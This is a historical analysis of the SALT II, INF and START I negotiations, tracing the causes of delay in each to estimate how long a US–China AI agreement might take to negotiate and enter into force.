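Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November and took its staff hostage. Five days later the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 9 to 6 for the treaty, a 60 percent majority that would have fallen short of the two-thirds needed in the full Senate. The committee also made ratification conditional on Soviet agreement that the statement on the Backfire bomber was legally binding.

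By the beginning of December nobody expected a floor debate before January. The Washington Post's *Senate SALT Debate Not Seen Likely to Begin This Year* (1979) attributed the delay to the Iranian crisis and a crowded calendar, including a tax bill on oil profits, and noted that both camps thought delay would help the opponents. Later that month the Armed Services Committee, which had no formal role in approving treaties, voted 10 to 0 to issue a report hostile to the treaty. The other seven members voted "present" because they thought the committee should not issue a report at all. On 17 December Carter replied to 19 senators who had written to him with serious concerns.

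Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December. On 3 January 1980 Carter asked Byrd to delay the debate. Carter said he still believed in the treaty, and he left it on the Senate's calendar, but the Senate never took it up.

### Whether the votes were there before Afghanistan

Carter blamed the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan for the delay, and people often cite it as the reason the treaty failed. His national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, said a year later that the Senate would probably have approved the treaty if negotiators had finished it 8 to 12 months earlier.

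There is good evidence that the treaty was in trouble before the crises in Iran and Afghanistan. *Arms Pact Outlook Called Dim Anyway* (Mohr, 1980) reported that informal polls of uncommitted senators, taken before the crises by The New York Times and others, showed a serious possibility of defeat. Edward Rowny, a general who had represented the Joint Chiefs at the talks and then testified against the treaty, recalled in an oral history that it had about 55 votes and had been "dead in the water for several months". Rowny had an interest in saying so, but Croker, who wanted the Senate to approve the treaty, also wrote that the votes were lacking. Croker is less reliable on the timing, since he dates Carter's request for a delay to shortly after the committee's report in November.

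Public support had also fallen before the hostage crisis. In polls by NBC News and the Associated Press that Platt cites, 72 percent favored the treaty in April 1979 and 43 percent in September, when 50 percent were opposed. The September poll may partly reflect the dispute over Cuba.

The treaty might still have passed. Carter could have won over some senators by promising more military spending, which was the main concern of Sam Nunn, an influential Democrat on the Armed Services Committee. Senators also had reasons to withhold their support until late in the debate, when they could get more in return for it. At the beginning of December, the chance of approval was probably somewhat below one half. After the invasion, it was close to zero for 1980, and Carter had a reason to postpone a vote he might have lost anyway.

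The slow negotiations probably contributed to the failure. If Carter had signed a treaty in late 1977, when he thought he was nearly done, it would have reached the Senate before the Cuban dispute, the hostage crisis and the invasion, at a time when fewer Americans wanted military superiority over the Soviet Union. It might still have failed, given the vote on Warnke. But a forecaster should expect longer negotiations to lower the chance of ratification, because they give political support more time to erode.

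In 1980, Carter's officials were still considering a crash effort to win approval by spring 1981, according to an Office of the Historian document. Reagan, who opposed the treaty, won the election that November.

### Observance without ratification

The Soviet Union did not ratify the treaty either. Carter still said in 1980 that the United States would comply as long as the Soviets did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. Reagan promised in May 1982 not to undercut the SALT agreements if Moscow showed equal restraint. He kept this policy in June 1985, although he had accused the Soviets of violations, and abandoned it on 26 May 1986. By then the treaty would already have expired had it been ratified.

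Without ratification, the two sides largely kept to the treaty's limits on adding weapons, including those on launchers with multiple warheads. But the Soviet Union never made the cut to 2,250, which would have required it to destroy weapons and would have been its largest concession. The two governments also argued about Soviet missile tests and new missile types.

Whether this mutual restraint counts as a deal depends on the question. If the question is when both governments would publicly accept common limits, 1980 is a reasonable answer, about seven and a half years after the first session. But the restraint was a political commitment that either leader could end with a speech, as Reagan did. It makes sense to record SALT II as unfinished when counting entry into force, and to count the restraint separately. Anyone asking about a US–China AI agreement should specify whether such restraint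 would be enough.

The United States and the Soviet Union held the first SALT II session on 21 November 1972 and signed the treaty 6.6 years later, on 18 June 1979. The treaty never entered into force. The main causes of delay were the dispute over the Backfire bomber and cruise missiles, the 1976 election, and the bargaining that followed Carter's attempt to replace the terms agreed at Vladivostok.

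## The INF Treaty, 1979–1988: breakdown, new leadership and quick completion

SALT II did not cover the missiles that most worried the West Europeans. In 1977 the Soviet Union had begun deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads and a range of about 5,000 kilometers. It could hit any capital in Western Europe, and the United States had nothing like it there. On 12 December 1979, while SALT II was stuck in the Senate, NATO made its dual-track decision. The United States would put 572 new missiles (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles) into five allied countries from 1983, and meanwhile offer to negotiate limits on such missiles with Moscow.

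The Soviet government at first refused to talk unless NATO dropped the deployment, then gave way in the summer of 1980. Delegations held about a month of preliminary talks in Geneva that autumn, but Reagan won the November election and his officials needed most of 1981 to settle on a position. The formal talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) opened in Geneva on 30 November 1981, almost two years after NATO's decision. Paul Nitze led the American delegation and Yuli Kvitsinsky the Soviet one.

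### The zero option and the walk in the woods

Twelve days before the first session, Reagan had proposed the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel all 572 missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled its SS-20s and its older SS-4s and SS-5s. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had recommended it in October while telling colleagues that the Soviets would "certainly reject" it, according to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of a biography of Nitze. He thought the United States would look good however they answered. Wittner reports in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that some officials later said the offer was meant to make the talks fail so that the deployment could go ahead, and that others denied this. Reagan may well have meant the offer sincerely, given his later behavior.

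The Soviets rejected the zero option. They proposed a ceiling of 300 missiles and aircraft on each side, with British and French forces counted on the American side, which would have left no room for the new American missiles. Time called the zero option "simply nonnegotiable" because Moscow would never scrap real missiles in return for American ones that did not yet exist. That was a sensible reading at the time, but six years later the two governments signed a treaty that went further.

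In July 1982 Nitze and Kvitsinsky worked out a compromise on a walk in the hills near Geneva, though Nitze had no authority to offer it. Each side would have 75 launchers in Europe. The Soviet Union would keep SS-20s, with three warheads each, for a total of 225 warheads. The United States would give up the Pershing II and deploy only cruise missiles, four to a launcher, for a total of 300. The Soviets would also freeze their SS-20s in Asia at 90.

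Both governments rejected it. The Pentagon objected that the United States would be giving up its fast ballistic missile while the Soviets kept theirs, and Reagan agreed. Moscow was not yet willing to accept any new American missiles in Europe, and it had some reason to think it could avoid them. Large crowds were protesting against the missiles in West Germany and Britain, and The Foreign Service Journal (2012) describes a continuing Soviet hope of getting one of the host countries to abandon NATO's plan. The negotiators had found a workable deal within eight months of the first session, and the next five years went mostly on getting the two governments to want one.

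### The walkout

*Cleared Copy of "Overview of the INF Negotiations"* (Staples, 1988), a history of the talks that the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency prepared for the Senate, describes how the United States moved away from its proposal of zero warheads for each side in 1983. In March it offered an equal number of warheads for each side, at any level up to 572, and then suggested figures between 50 and 450. The Soviets rejected all of these offers. On 26 October the new Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to cut the SS-20s in Europe to about 140, carrying 420 warheads, if NATO canceled its deployment entirely. On 15 November the United States proposed the same number, 420 warheads, for each side worldwide, but the two governments still disagreed about whether the United States could have any.

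The West German parliament voted for the deployment on 22 November 1983, and the Soviet delegation walked out the next day. Time's *A Soviet Walkout* called the departure inevitable after that vote. The parallel strategic arms talks broke off in December.

Moscow also lacked leaders able to change course. Brezhnev had died in November 1982. Andropov was seriously ill for much of his time in office and died in February 1984, and his successor, Konstantin Chernenko, died in March 1985, so the leadership changed three times in 28 months. Savranskaya and Blanton argue in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that in such a centralized system, the leaders' incapacity produced only paranoia and inertia.

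The Soviets nevertheless agreed to resume talks while Chernenko was in charge. On 22 November 1984, a day short of a year after the walkout, the two governments announced new negotiations on nuclear and space weapons. Secretary of State George Shultz and Gromyko agreed in January on separate groups for strategic weapons, intermediate-range missiles, and defenses and space. The talks opened on 12 March 1985, the day after Mikhail Gorbachev became general secretary, so he inherited them.

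There are two plausible reasons why the Soviets returned to the talks. The first is that staying away had not stopped the American deployment. By the end of 1984 the United States had 102 of the new missiles ready for use. The Soviets had agreed to return by then, although a table in the history that Staples circulated lists no missiles in Belgium or the Netherlands at that point. The Foreign Service Journal therefore cannot be right that Moscow came back only when the last host country had accepted its missiles. The second reason is that the danger had frightened both sides. Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, recalls that in autumn 1983 Moscow apparently mistook a NATO exercise, Able Archer, for preparations to attack. He notes that talks resumed once the worst of the crisis had passed, and thinks such moments can be unusually good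 for arms control.

### Reykjavik and the package

The two sides were no closer in March 1985 than they had been at the walkout. The Soviet position began to shift that October, when Soviet negotiators in Geneva informally accepted that some American missiles might stay in Europe for a while. On 15 January 1986 Gorbachev proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by the year 2000. In the first stage both countries would remove their intermediate-range missiles from Europe, and the Soviet Union would no longer keep some to offset British and French forces. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev and a few experts on the General Staff had written the plan. Gorbachev took it more seriously than its drafters, who, according to Savranskaya and Blanton, put the chance of American acceptance close to zero, much as Weinberger had with his own proposal in 1981.

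Gorbachev and Reagan met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. They agreed in principle that each side could keep 100 intermediate-range warheads, none of them in Europe. The Soviet ones would stay in Asia and the American ones on US territory. Gorbachev stopped asking for compensation for British and French nuclear forces. But he made the whole deal conditional on confining the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's program to develop missile defenses, to laboratory research. Reagan refused, and they went home without an agreement.

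Gorbachev gave up that condition four and a half months later. Savranskaya and Blanton trace the decision to a memorandum of 25 February 1987 from his adviser Alexander Yakovlev. Yakovlev argued that if Gorbachev wanted a strategic weapons treaty while Reagan was president, he had to sign a separate one on intermediate-range missiles as soon as possible. Gorbachev had also come to worry less about SDI, partly because Soviet scientists told him it would not work. At the next day's Politburo meeting, Gorbachev complained that the Geneva talks were reaching a dead end. Gromyko suggested taking the SS-20s out of the package, though he admitted this would be a step backwards, according to the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments* (1987). Gorbachev announced the change on 28 February.

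There was good reason to doubt that the Soviets would keep these missiles separate from other issues. By the agency history's count, they had now tied the missiles to other issues or untied them at least four times. They had tied them in March 1985, untied them at the Geneva summit that November and tied them again at Reykjavik.

This time the change held, and the talks moved quickly. The United States proposed a draft treaty on 4 March, and the Soviets answered with their own on 27 April. By 1 June the delegations had a joint text, with many disputed passages in brackets. On 22 July Gorbachev accepted the "double global zero", meaning that both countries would destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, in Asia as well as Europe. West German Pershing IA missiles, which carried American warheads, remained one obstacle until 26 August, when Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised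 to dismantle them once the two powers had carried out the treaty. Shultz and the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, announced an agreement in principle in mid-September.

Gorbachev had to overrule his military to reach an agreement. In April he agreed with Shultz to include the SS-23, a new missile that the Soviets had tested only to 400 kilometers, below the treaty's lower limit of 500. He left Akhromeyev out of that part of the meeting. Defense Minister Sergei Sokolov called the concession a "state crime". In late May a young West German, Mathias Rust, flew a light aircraft through Soviet air defenses and landed near Red Square, and Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace Sokolov. Savranskaya and Blanton add that an internal Soviet paper from that October put the missile's real range at up to 600 kilometers, so the Americans had a good case for including it.

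### How inspection became acceptable

Before 1986 the Soviet Union had mostly treated foreign inspectors as spies. It made its first clear concession in a separate negotiation in Stockholm, where 35 countries agreed in September 1986 to let inspectors observe large military exercises in Europe. The Federation of American Scientists' *Nitze on INF Terminology* reproduces a passage in which Shevardnadze later described this as a historic threshold. At Reykjavik the next month, Gorbachev accepted on-site inspection of intermediate-range missiles in principle.

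The United States insisted on inspectors partly because a treaty without them would have been hard to sell at home. *To Catch a Treaty Cheater*, a critical 1988 commentary in the Los Angeles Times, argued that years of official claims about Soviet cheating had persuaded much of the public that only inspectors could prevent it.

In March 1987 the Soviets went further and publicly endorsed inspections at any time and in any place. The United States had proposed something similar, but now had to consider Soviet inspectors visiting its own secret facilities and private companies. After Gorbachev accepted the double zero, Washington dropped its demand for such inspections and settled for inspections at listed sites. The two main accounts disagree about how serious the Soviet offer was. Savranskaya and Blanton believe Moscow was ready to go beyond the American position. The agency history says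 Soviet negotiators could not explain key parts of their own proposal and suggests that much of it was for show. Both could be true, since Gorbachev was moving faster than his delegation.

The complete ban made inspection easier. If each side had kept 100 warheads, inspectors would have had to count missiles and work out which ones were legal. Under a ban, any missile they found after the destruction deadline would be a violation.

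Even so, inspection added a lot of drafting. Besides the treaty, the delegations wrote a memorandum listing every missile, launcher and base, and separate protocols on destruction and inspection. The Soviets at first assumed that inspectors would count whatever their hosts showed them. The Americans wanted inspectors to be able to look inside anything big enough to hide a missile, and the Soviets eventually agreed. The two sides also had to decide how much notice an inspection team would give, whose aircraft would carry it and what equipment it could bring.

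In October 1987 the Soviets disclosed another problem. The first stage of the SS-20 looked the same from outside as the first stage of the SS-25, a long-range missile they would keep assembling at a plant in Votkinsk. They proposed letting American inspectors watch the plant's gates. The final text let each side station 30 inspectors at one of the other's plants, the Americans at Votkinsk and the Soviets at Magna, Utah. The inspectors could scan every missile canister that left and open eight a year.

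Many of the missiles were in allied countries, so those governments also had to consent. The five NATO hosts signed their agreement with Washington on 11 December, three days after the treaty was signed. The last batch of Soviet data arrived on 2 December, and on the eve of the signing the Americans still had no photograph of an SS-20 outside its canister. The State Department thought the missing photograph too trivial to delay the ceremony, but Rowny recalls that Reagan insisted on getting it. He got it, and he and Gorbachev signed the treaty in Washington on 8 December.

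The United States had proposed the first of these documents in May and the inspection protocol only on 14 September, so most of the detailed work took about seven months. Inspection set the pace of the final weeks, when the ban itself was no longer in dispute. But working out inspection took months, compared with the years spent arguing over whether to have a ban. The two governments also left some details until after they had signed the treaty. In December 1989 they signed another memorandum, with six annexes, on matters such as inspectors' equipment, housing and meals, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

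### Counting the years

The Senate approved the treaty in late May 1988, and it entered into force on 1 June. It required the Soviet Union to destroy 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

| Starting date | Years to signature | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| NATO decision, 12 December 1979 | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| First formal session, 30 November 1981 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Talks resume, 12 March 1985 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
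| Gorbachev separates the missiles from SDI, 28 February 1987 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

If we counted from the preliminary talks of 1980, the time to signature would be about seven years. The default rule excludes those talks because they were meant to prepare for a negotiation.

There were no talks for more than 15 months, from the walkout to March 1985. Without that gap, the negotiations took about 4.7 years, which is the right figure for judging how hard the subject was to negotiate. But a base rate should use the full six years, because nobody can know at the first session whether one side will walk out.

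The time already spent was a poor guide to the time remaining. After the walk in the woods, agreement could have looked a few months away, but it took more than five years. At the beginning of 1987, the talks were five years old and the Reykjavik summit had just failed, yet the two leaders signed the treaty that December. Sokov compares negotiations to climbing a hill, slow on the way up and much faster past the top. The comparison fits 1987 well, but during the slow phase it is hard to tell when the faster one will begin.

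### Why it happened in 1987

American officials gave most of the credit to the Western deployments. The agency history names American persistence and allied solidarity as the main reasons for success. It was written for senators who were about to vote on the treaty, which gave the agency a reason to favor this explanation, but a good deal of evidence supports the officials' view. Until late 1983, the United States could offer to give up only planned missiles. Gottemoeller notes more generally that weapons sometimes have to be built before governments can reduce them. The Pershing II particularly alarmed the Soviets because it could reach targets in their country in under 15 minutes. Gorbachev later wrote that the treaty had removed "a pistol held to our head" (quoted in Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, *The INF Treaty of 1987*, 2021).

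The deployments alone cannot explain the timing. Their first effect was to end the talks, and for months after talks resumed, the Soviets kept demanding that the Americans remove their missiles while the Soviets kept many of theirs. If the deployments do explain part of the timing, a forecaster should expect little progress until the side that is behind has something to give up.

Brookings (2016) points to the Soviet economy, which led Gorbachev to question the country's military spending. That probably made him want agreements in general, but it explains the INF Treaty less well, since the Soviet Union had already paid for the missiles and would now have to pay to destroy them. The economy had also been in trouble under his predecessors, who did not compromise. Economic strain of this kind might make a deal more likely over a decade, but be of little use for forecasting whether one will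 happen in a particular year.

Gorbachev accepted much larger cuts than the United States did, gave up the link to SDI and replaced a defense minister, all against his generals' opposition. These actions are the strongest evidence for his personal role. Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* credits him, rather than American firmness, with changing the whole US–Soviet relationship. But he made the decisive concession only after almost two years in office, and Reagan also wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons. Some successions are foreseeable, because leaders are old or ill or face an election, but the direction of the change is much harder to predict, and only the last of the three Soviet successions led to a treaty.

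The explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in April 1986 is a fourth possible explanation. Gorbachev often said that it had taught him what nuclear war would mean, and the delay in admitting the accident discredited official secrecy. But its effect on the treaty was probably small. Gorbachev had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons three months before the accident, and in the Geneva round of May and June 1986 his negotiators still refused to discuss inspection in any detail. Chernobyl may have helped him overcome resistance to openness at home, and the Stockholm agreement came five months later. It is a reminder to forecasters that surprises can help a negotiation as well as harm it.

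The deployments probably made a bargain possible, and Gorbachev is the reason the two countries reached it in 1987 rather than years later or not at all. Reagan had a reason to hurry because he was due to leave office in January 1989. Of these influences, only his departure had a date that a forecaster could have known in advance.

The United States and the Soviet Union held the first INF session on 30 November 1981 and signed the treaty six years later, on 8 December 1987. It entered into force about six months later, on 1 June 1988. The main causes of delay were the dispute over whether the United States could deploy any missiles in Europe, a Soviet walkout of more than 15 months, and the Soviet attempt to tie the treaty to limits on missile defense.

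## START I, 1982–1994: the longest case

On 29 June 1982, seven months after the INF talks opened, separate US and Soviet delegations met in Geneva to begin negotiating cuts in strategic weapons. The Reagan administration named these the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) because it objected that SALT II had only capped the two forces. George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 31 July 1991. It entered into force on 5 December 1994, nearly three years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

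### Opening positions and the suspension

At the first session the United States proposed a limit of 5,000 warheads on each side's ballistic missiles, no more than half of them on ICBMs. The proposal would also have limited each side to 850 missiles, of which 110 could be heavy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) Chronology*. The Soviet Union had 308 heavy missiles and would have had to scrap almost two thirds of them, while the United States had none. Limits on bombers, where the United States led, would have waited for a second phase.

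The Soviet offer was just as lopsided. A Soviet document in a University of Maryland archive describes a ceiling of 1,800 missiles and bombers on each side by 1990, a quarter below the SALT II figure. It also describes a ban on all cruise missiles with ranges over 600 kilometers, at a time when the United States was ahead in cruise missiles. Mobbs writes in *CBMs Stabilizing Strategic Nuclear Competition* that Moscow made its proposed cuts conditional on the United States putting no intermediate-range missiles in Europe. Those missiles began to arrive in November 1983, and on 8 December the Soviets refused to set a date for the next round.

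The talks resumed on 12 March 1985, after a 15-month pause. The pause probably delayed the treaty by less than 15 months, because neither government's opening offer gave the other much basis for negotiation.

### What the two sides had agreed by 1988

Gorbachev came to power as the talks resumed, and the two governments settled most of the main numbers in under three years. In September 1985 Shevardnadze proposed cutting strategic missiles by half, with a limit of 6,000 warheads. Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed the principle of a 50 percent cut that November. At Reykjavik, a working group under Nitze and Akhromeyev turned that principle into limits. In *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2021), Nazarkin, who led the Soviet delegation from April 1989, calls the Reykjavik terms the skeleton of the treaty, although each side relied on its own record of them.

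| | Reykjavik, October 1986 | Washington, December 1987 | Treaty, July 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles and heavy bombers | 1,600 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Warheads, as counted | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Of these, on ballistic missiles | Not settled | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| Of these, on heavy missiles | A cut, with no agreed number | 1,540 | 1,540 |
| Of these, on mobile ICBMs | Not settled | Not settled | 1,100 |
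| Sea-launched cruise missiles | Separate limit, no number | Not settled | 880, in a separate political commitment |

By December 1987, five and a half years after the first session, the two sides had agreed on nearly every important number, but they needed another 3.6 years to finish the treaty.

Reagan had hoped to sign START I before he left office in January 1989. In a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1988), he listed the remaining disputes: mobile ICBMs, sea-launched cruise missiles, how to count cruise missiles on bombers, a separate limit on ICBM warheads, heavy missile modernization, and the Soviet attempt to tie the treaty to SDI.

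### Missile defense

In May 1986 the Soviets offered to cut strategic weapons if both sides promised to stay in the ABM Treaty for 15 to 20 years. At Reykjavik they reduced the period to ten years. The United States later offered up to seven, but insisted on being free to leave afterwards. It also interpreted the treaty as permitting tests of SDI components in space, which the Soviets disputed. At the 1987 Washington summit the two sides left the dispute unresolved by agreeing on a sentence that each could interpret in its own way.

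Gorbachev stopped linking intermediate-range missiles to SDI in February 1987, but he kept linking strategic weapons to it for another two and a half years. Nazarkin says he suggested a way out to Shevardnadze in February 1986. The Soviet Union would drop its demand for a legal promise and declare that it would leave START if the United States violated the ABM Treaty. Shevardnadze took notes and did not react. In September 1989, Shevardnadze offered more or less this to Secretary of State James Baker in Wyoming, and Baker accepted. Nazarkin has an interest in telling the story this way, but the Office of the Historian confirms the concession. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, Russia stayed in START.

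The dispute may have delayed the treaty by less than the four and a half years it lasted. The delegations kept drafting throughout, and they needed another 22 months to finish after it ended. But neither government had much reason to make its last concessions on warheads while the treaty might still fail over something else.

### The 1989 review

The talks stopped for seven months between rounds, from 16 November 1988 to mid-June 1989. Although Bush had been Reagan's vice president, before resuming the talks he ordered a review of all US arms control policy, which the White House's *Review of United States Arms Control Policies* (1989) dates to 3 April. Linton Brooks, then on the National Security Council staff and later the chief negotiator, thought a restart before mid-June was unrealistic. In *Memorandum From Linton Brooks of the National Security Council Staff*, he predicted that agencies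 would reopen recent decisions that had gone against them.

Some of the delay was political. Davis (1989), in *Memorandum From Richard Davis of the National Security Council Staff*, describes officials looking for places to put "a Bush imprint on START". But they were also looking for American proposals that the United States could not accept if the Soviets agreed to them. One was a ban on mobile ICBMs, which the United States had been proposing since 1985. Bush had just asked Congress to fund two types of American mobile missile. Baker withdrew the proposal in Wyoming, on condition that Congress funded them.

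George H. W. Bush's review took about five months from his inauguration, close to the six months that Nixon's review had delayed SALT I. These are only two cases, but a forecaster should probably allow around half a year for a new president's review, even if the previous president was from the same party.

### Weapons that were hard to count

A bomber can carry 16 bombs one day and none the next, so neither side could verify how many weapons the other's bombers had on board. The negotiators therefore counted each type of bomber as a fixed number of warheads. At Reykjavik they agreed that a bomber carrying only bombs and short-range missiles would count as one. In 1989 Bush's national security adviser, Scowcroft, passed on a staff estimate that the United States would probably deploy more than 9,000 warheads under the limit of 6,000 (*Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National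 Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*). The real cut would be 25 to 30 percent. Nazarkin considers the bomber counting rule the largest Soviet concession in the treaty.

The counting rule for bombers with long-range cruise missiles took longer to settle. The Americans wanted each bomber to count as ten warheads, and the Soviets wanted it to count as the most missiles it could carry. In May 1990 ministers agreed that the first 150 American bombers could carry up to 20 cruise missiles each but count as ten warheads. The United States could therefore have 3,000 missiles on these bombers and count only 1,500. Soviet bombers could carry up to 12 and count as eight. They had no bases near American territory, so they had to carry enough fuel to fly home and could not carry as many missiles.

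The two sides also had to define "long-range". The Soviets wanted 600 kilometers, as in SALT II. The Americans asked for 1,500, then 1,000, and finally 800, because they were testing a new missile, Tacit Rainbow, with that range. Baker accepted 600 early on 19 May 1990, a few hours before he was due to leave Moscow. In return, the Soviets accepted his assurance that Tacit Rainbow would never carry a nuclear warhead. The United States later canceled the missile.

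Sea-launched cruise missiles were another American advantage, and in 1989 the Soviets still said they would not sign a treaty without limits on them. The United States knew of no way to verify such limits without inspections more intrusive than it would accept. The two governments eventually agreed to a limit of 880 outside the treaty, as a political commitment backed by annual declarations. In late 1989 Nazarkin had informally discussed a similar solution with Richard Burt, the American chief negotiator. It leaked to The New York Times, and Moscow reprimanded Nazarkin for straying from his instructions.

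Mobile ICBMs were a harder problem because they survive an attack by being difficult to find, so measures that helped inspectors count them would also have helped an enemy hit them. Both sides eventually accepted a limit of 1,100 warheads on these missiles and restrictions on where they could be based or moved.

### Inspection and the last two years

The first draft, in 1982, was 59 pages long. By June 1989 the joint draft had reached 400 pages, with many disputed passages. Brooks told the closing session that the finished treaty ran to more than 600 pages, with 12 kinds of inspection and over 80 kinds of notification, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* (1991). The inspection protocol alone has 18 sections and 12 annexes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol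 on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*.

The INF negotiators, who were banning a class of missiles outright, had worked out most of the verification details in about seven months. Under START both sides would keep thousands of warheads, so inspectors would have to check whether either side had more than the treaty allowed.

The American approach to missiles also left almost no room for undetected cheating, according to the paper that Scowcroft sent Bush. It suggested asking instead whether a violation would matter militarily, which is the traditional test that Miller describes. In the paper's example, 500 hidden weapons would probably change little if each side had 10,000, since they would add only 5 percent, but they would add 50 percent if each side had 1,000. Deeper cuts therefore need better verification, which takes longer to negotiate.

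At Malta in December 1989, Bush and Gorbachev set a June 1990 deadline for a treaty. The Heritage Foundation's *Bush Should Move Full Speed on Conventional Arms Limits, Slow on Nuclear* reported that some of Bush's senior advisers expected it to take at least another year and a half. In June 1990 the presidents could sign only a joint statement of what they had agreed so far. The advisers were right, as the treaty was signed 20 months after Malta.

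Opponents in both capitals caused some of the delay. Oleg Baklanov, the Communist Party's secretary for defense, questioned in March 1990 whether the Soviet Union needed the treaty at all, and Gorbachev had to overrule him. Washington, often on Scowcroft's personal instructions, rejected tentative deals that Burt had made in Geneva.

After the Gulf War, with the Soviet economy collapsing, Bush told his officials to finish the treaty before a summer summit in Moscow. Scowcroft thought the end of July was possible, according to a memorandum he wrote for a meeting on 6 June (*Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, 1991). Three difficult questions remained: how far a side could lower the number of warheads counted on a missile, what made a missile a new type, and how much missile test data a side could withhold. Rowny recalls about 100 open issues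 in mid-June, though Scowcroft thought most of the remaining ones were minor.

On 4 July Nazarkin took Brooks aside at the American ambassador's reception in Geneva, and they agreed that only the two chiefs of staff, Generals Mikhail Moiseyev and Colin Powell, could settle the military questions. The generals settled them in Washington that month. The delegations worked through the night of 28 July and initialed the text the next day, leaving the currency for paying certain costs to be decided later.

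After the Wyoming meeting removed missile defense as an obstacle, the negotiators spent most of the remaining 22 months on how to count and check weapons. This detail probably added one to two years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative judges the result too complicated and expensive, but says the verification rules remained valuable until the treaty expired in 2009.

### From two parties to five

In October 1990 the Soviet delegation asked for the right to build new silos for heavy missiles to replace eliminated ones. When Burt asked why, Nazarkin said informally that accidents or internal political developments might make it necessary. Burt asked whether he meant Kazakhstan, which had 104 of these missiles and a strong anti-nuclear movement, and Nazarkin nodded. Ten months later Baklanov joined an attempted coup against Gorbachev, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had dissolved.

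According to PIR Center's *Three Years in the Making* (2024), the Soviet Union had about 12,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty was signed, and roughly a third of them were in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus. The negotiators had written the treaty for two parties, but after the Soviet Union broke up, four governments had to divide up its inspection quotas, costs and schedules for destroying weapons.

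The United States and the four republics signed the Lisbon Protocol on 23 May 1992, almost ten months after START was signed. It made all five parties to the treaty, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine promised to join the NPT as non-nuclear states "in the shortest possible time". The State Department's *START Treaty Lisbon Protocol* (1992) provides that the treaty enters into force only when the last of the republics has exchanged ratification documents with the United States, so any one of them could hold it up.

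Kazakhstan's parliament approved the treaty in July 1992, the US Senate on 1 October and the Russian parliament on 4 November. But Russia attached the condition that it would not exchange ratification documents until the other three republics had met all their Lisbon obligations, including joining the NPT (Federation of American Scientists, 1996). Belarus joined in July 1993 and Kazakhstan in February 1994.

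Ukraine held out longest. Its parliament approved START in November 1993 with reservations that the United States could not accept and that put Ukraine's promise to join the NPT in doubt. In January 1994 Bill Clinton, Boris Yeltsin and the Ukrainian president, Leonid Kravchuk, signed a Trilateral Statement to resolve the dispute. In February the parliament accepted that the Lisbon promise applied to Ukraine but still refused to join the NPT.

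Ukraine finally joined on 5 December 1994, at a summit in Budapest. The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Signs Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* reported that Ukraine received security assurances from the United States, Russia and Britain in exchange. Eric Edelman writes in a paper for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments that the signatories also agreed to compensate Ukraine for the weapons. So holding out gained Ukraine something, although Russia broke its promise to respect Ukraine's borders when it seized Crimea in 2014.

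The United States and Russia had both approved the treaty within 15 months of its signing, and without Russia's condition it could have taken effect much sooner. Waiting for the republics took the other 25 months. PIR Center blames Ukraine for the delay and says Kazakhstan joined the NPT swiftly, but Kazakhstan did not join until February 1994, so Ukraine alone accounts for only the last ten months.

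The United States started cutting before the treaty entered into force. It began removing Minuteman II missiles in July 1992 and destroying their silos in December 1993. Inspections under the treaty began only in March 1995.

### Counting the years

| Starting date | Years to signature | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| First session, 29 June 1982 | 9.1 | 12.4 |
| Talks resume, 12 March 1985 | 6.4 | 9.7 |
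| Main limits agreed, 10 December 1987 | 3.6 | 7.0 |
| Wyoming meeting, 23 September 1989 | 1.9 | 5.2 |

START I, signed in July 1991, took effect almost three years later than a forecaster could reasonably have expected at the time. The ABM and INF treaties had each taken effect within about six months of signature, so early 1992 would have been a sensible estimate for START.

Detailed verification and the change of parties each added roughly one to two years. A forecaster could have anticipated the first delay at the opening session in 1982 by asking whether inspectors would have to count permitted weapons or only look for banned ones, since counting would take longer to negotiate. Nobody could have predicted then when the Soviet Union would collapse. Forecasts can best allow for such events by leaving substantial probability on very long delays. A two-party agreement may also need new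 parties without a country breaking up, if other governments come to control what it limits.

The United States and the Soviet Union held the first START session on 29 June 1982 and signed the treaty 9.1 years later, on 31 July 1991. It entered into force after a further 3.3 years, on 5 December 1994. The main causes of delay were the Soviet suspension of the talks, the attempt to tie the treaty to limits on missile defense, the detailed rules for counting and inspection, and the Soviet collapse, after which three more governments had to approve the treaty.

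## New START, 2009–2011: one year under a deadline

START I took effect on 5 December 1994 for fifteen years, so its limits and inspections were due to end on 5 December 2009. On 1 April 2009, Barack Obama, ten weeks into his presidency, met the Russian president, Dmitry Medvedev, in London. They told their negotiators to write a replacement before START I expired. The presidents signed the replacement, New START, on 8 April 2010.

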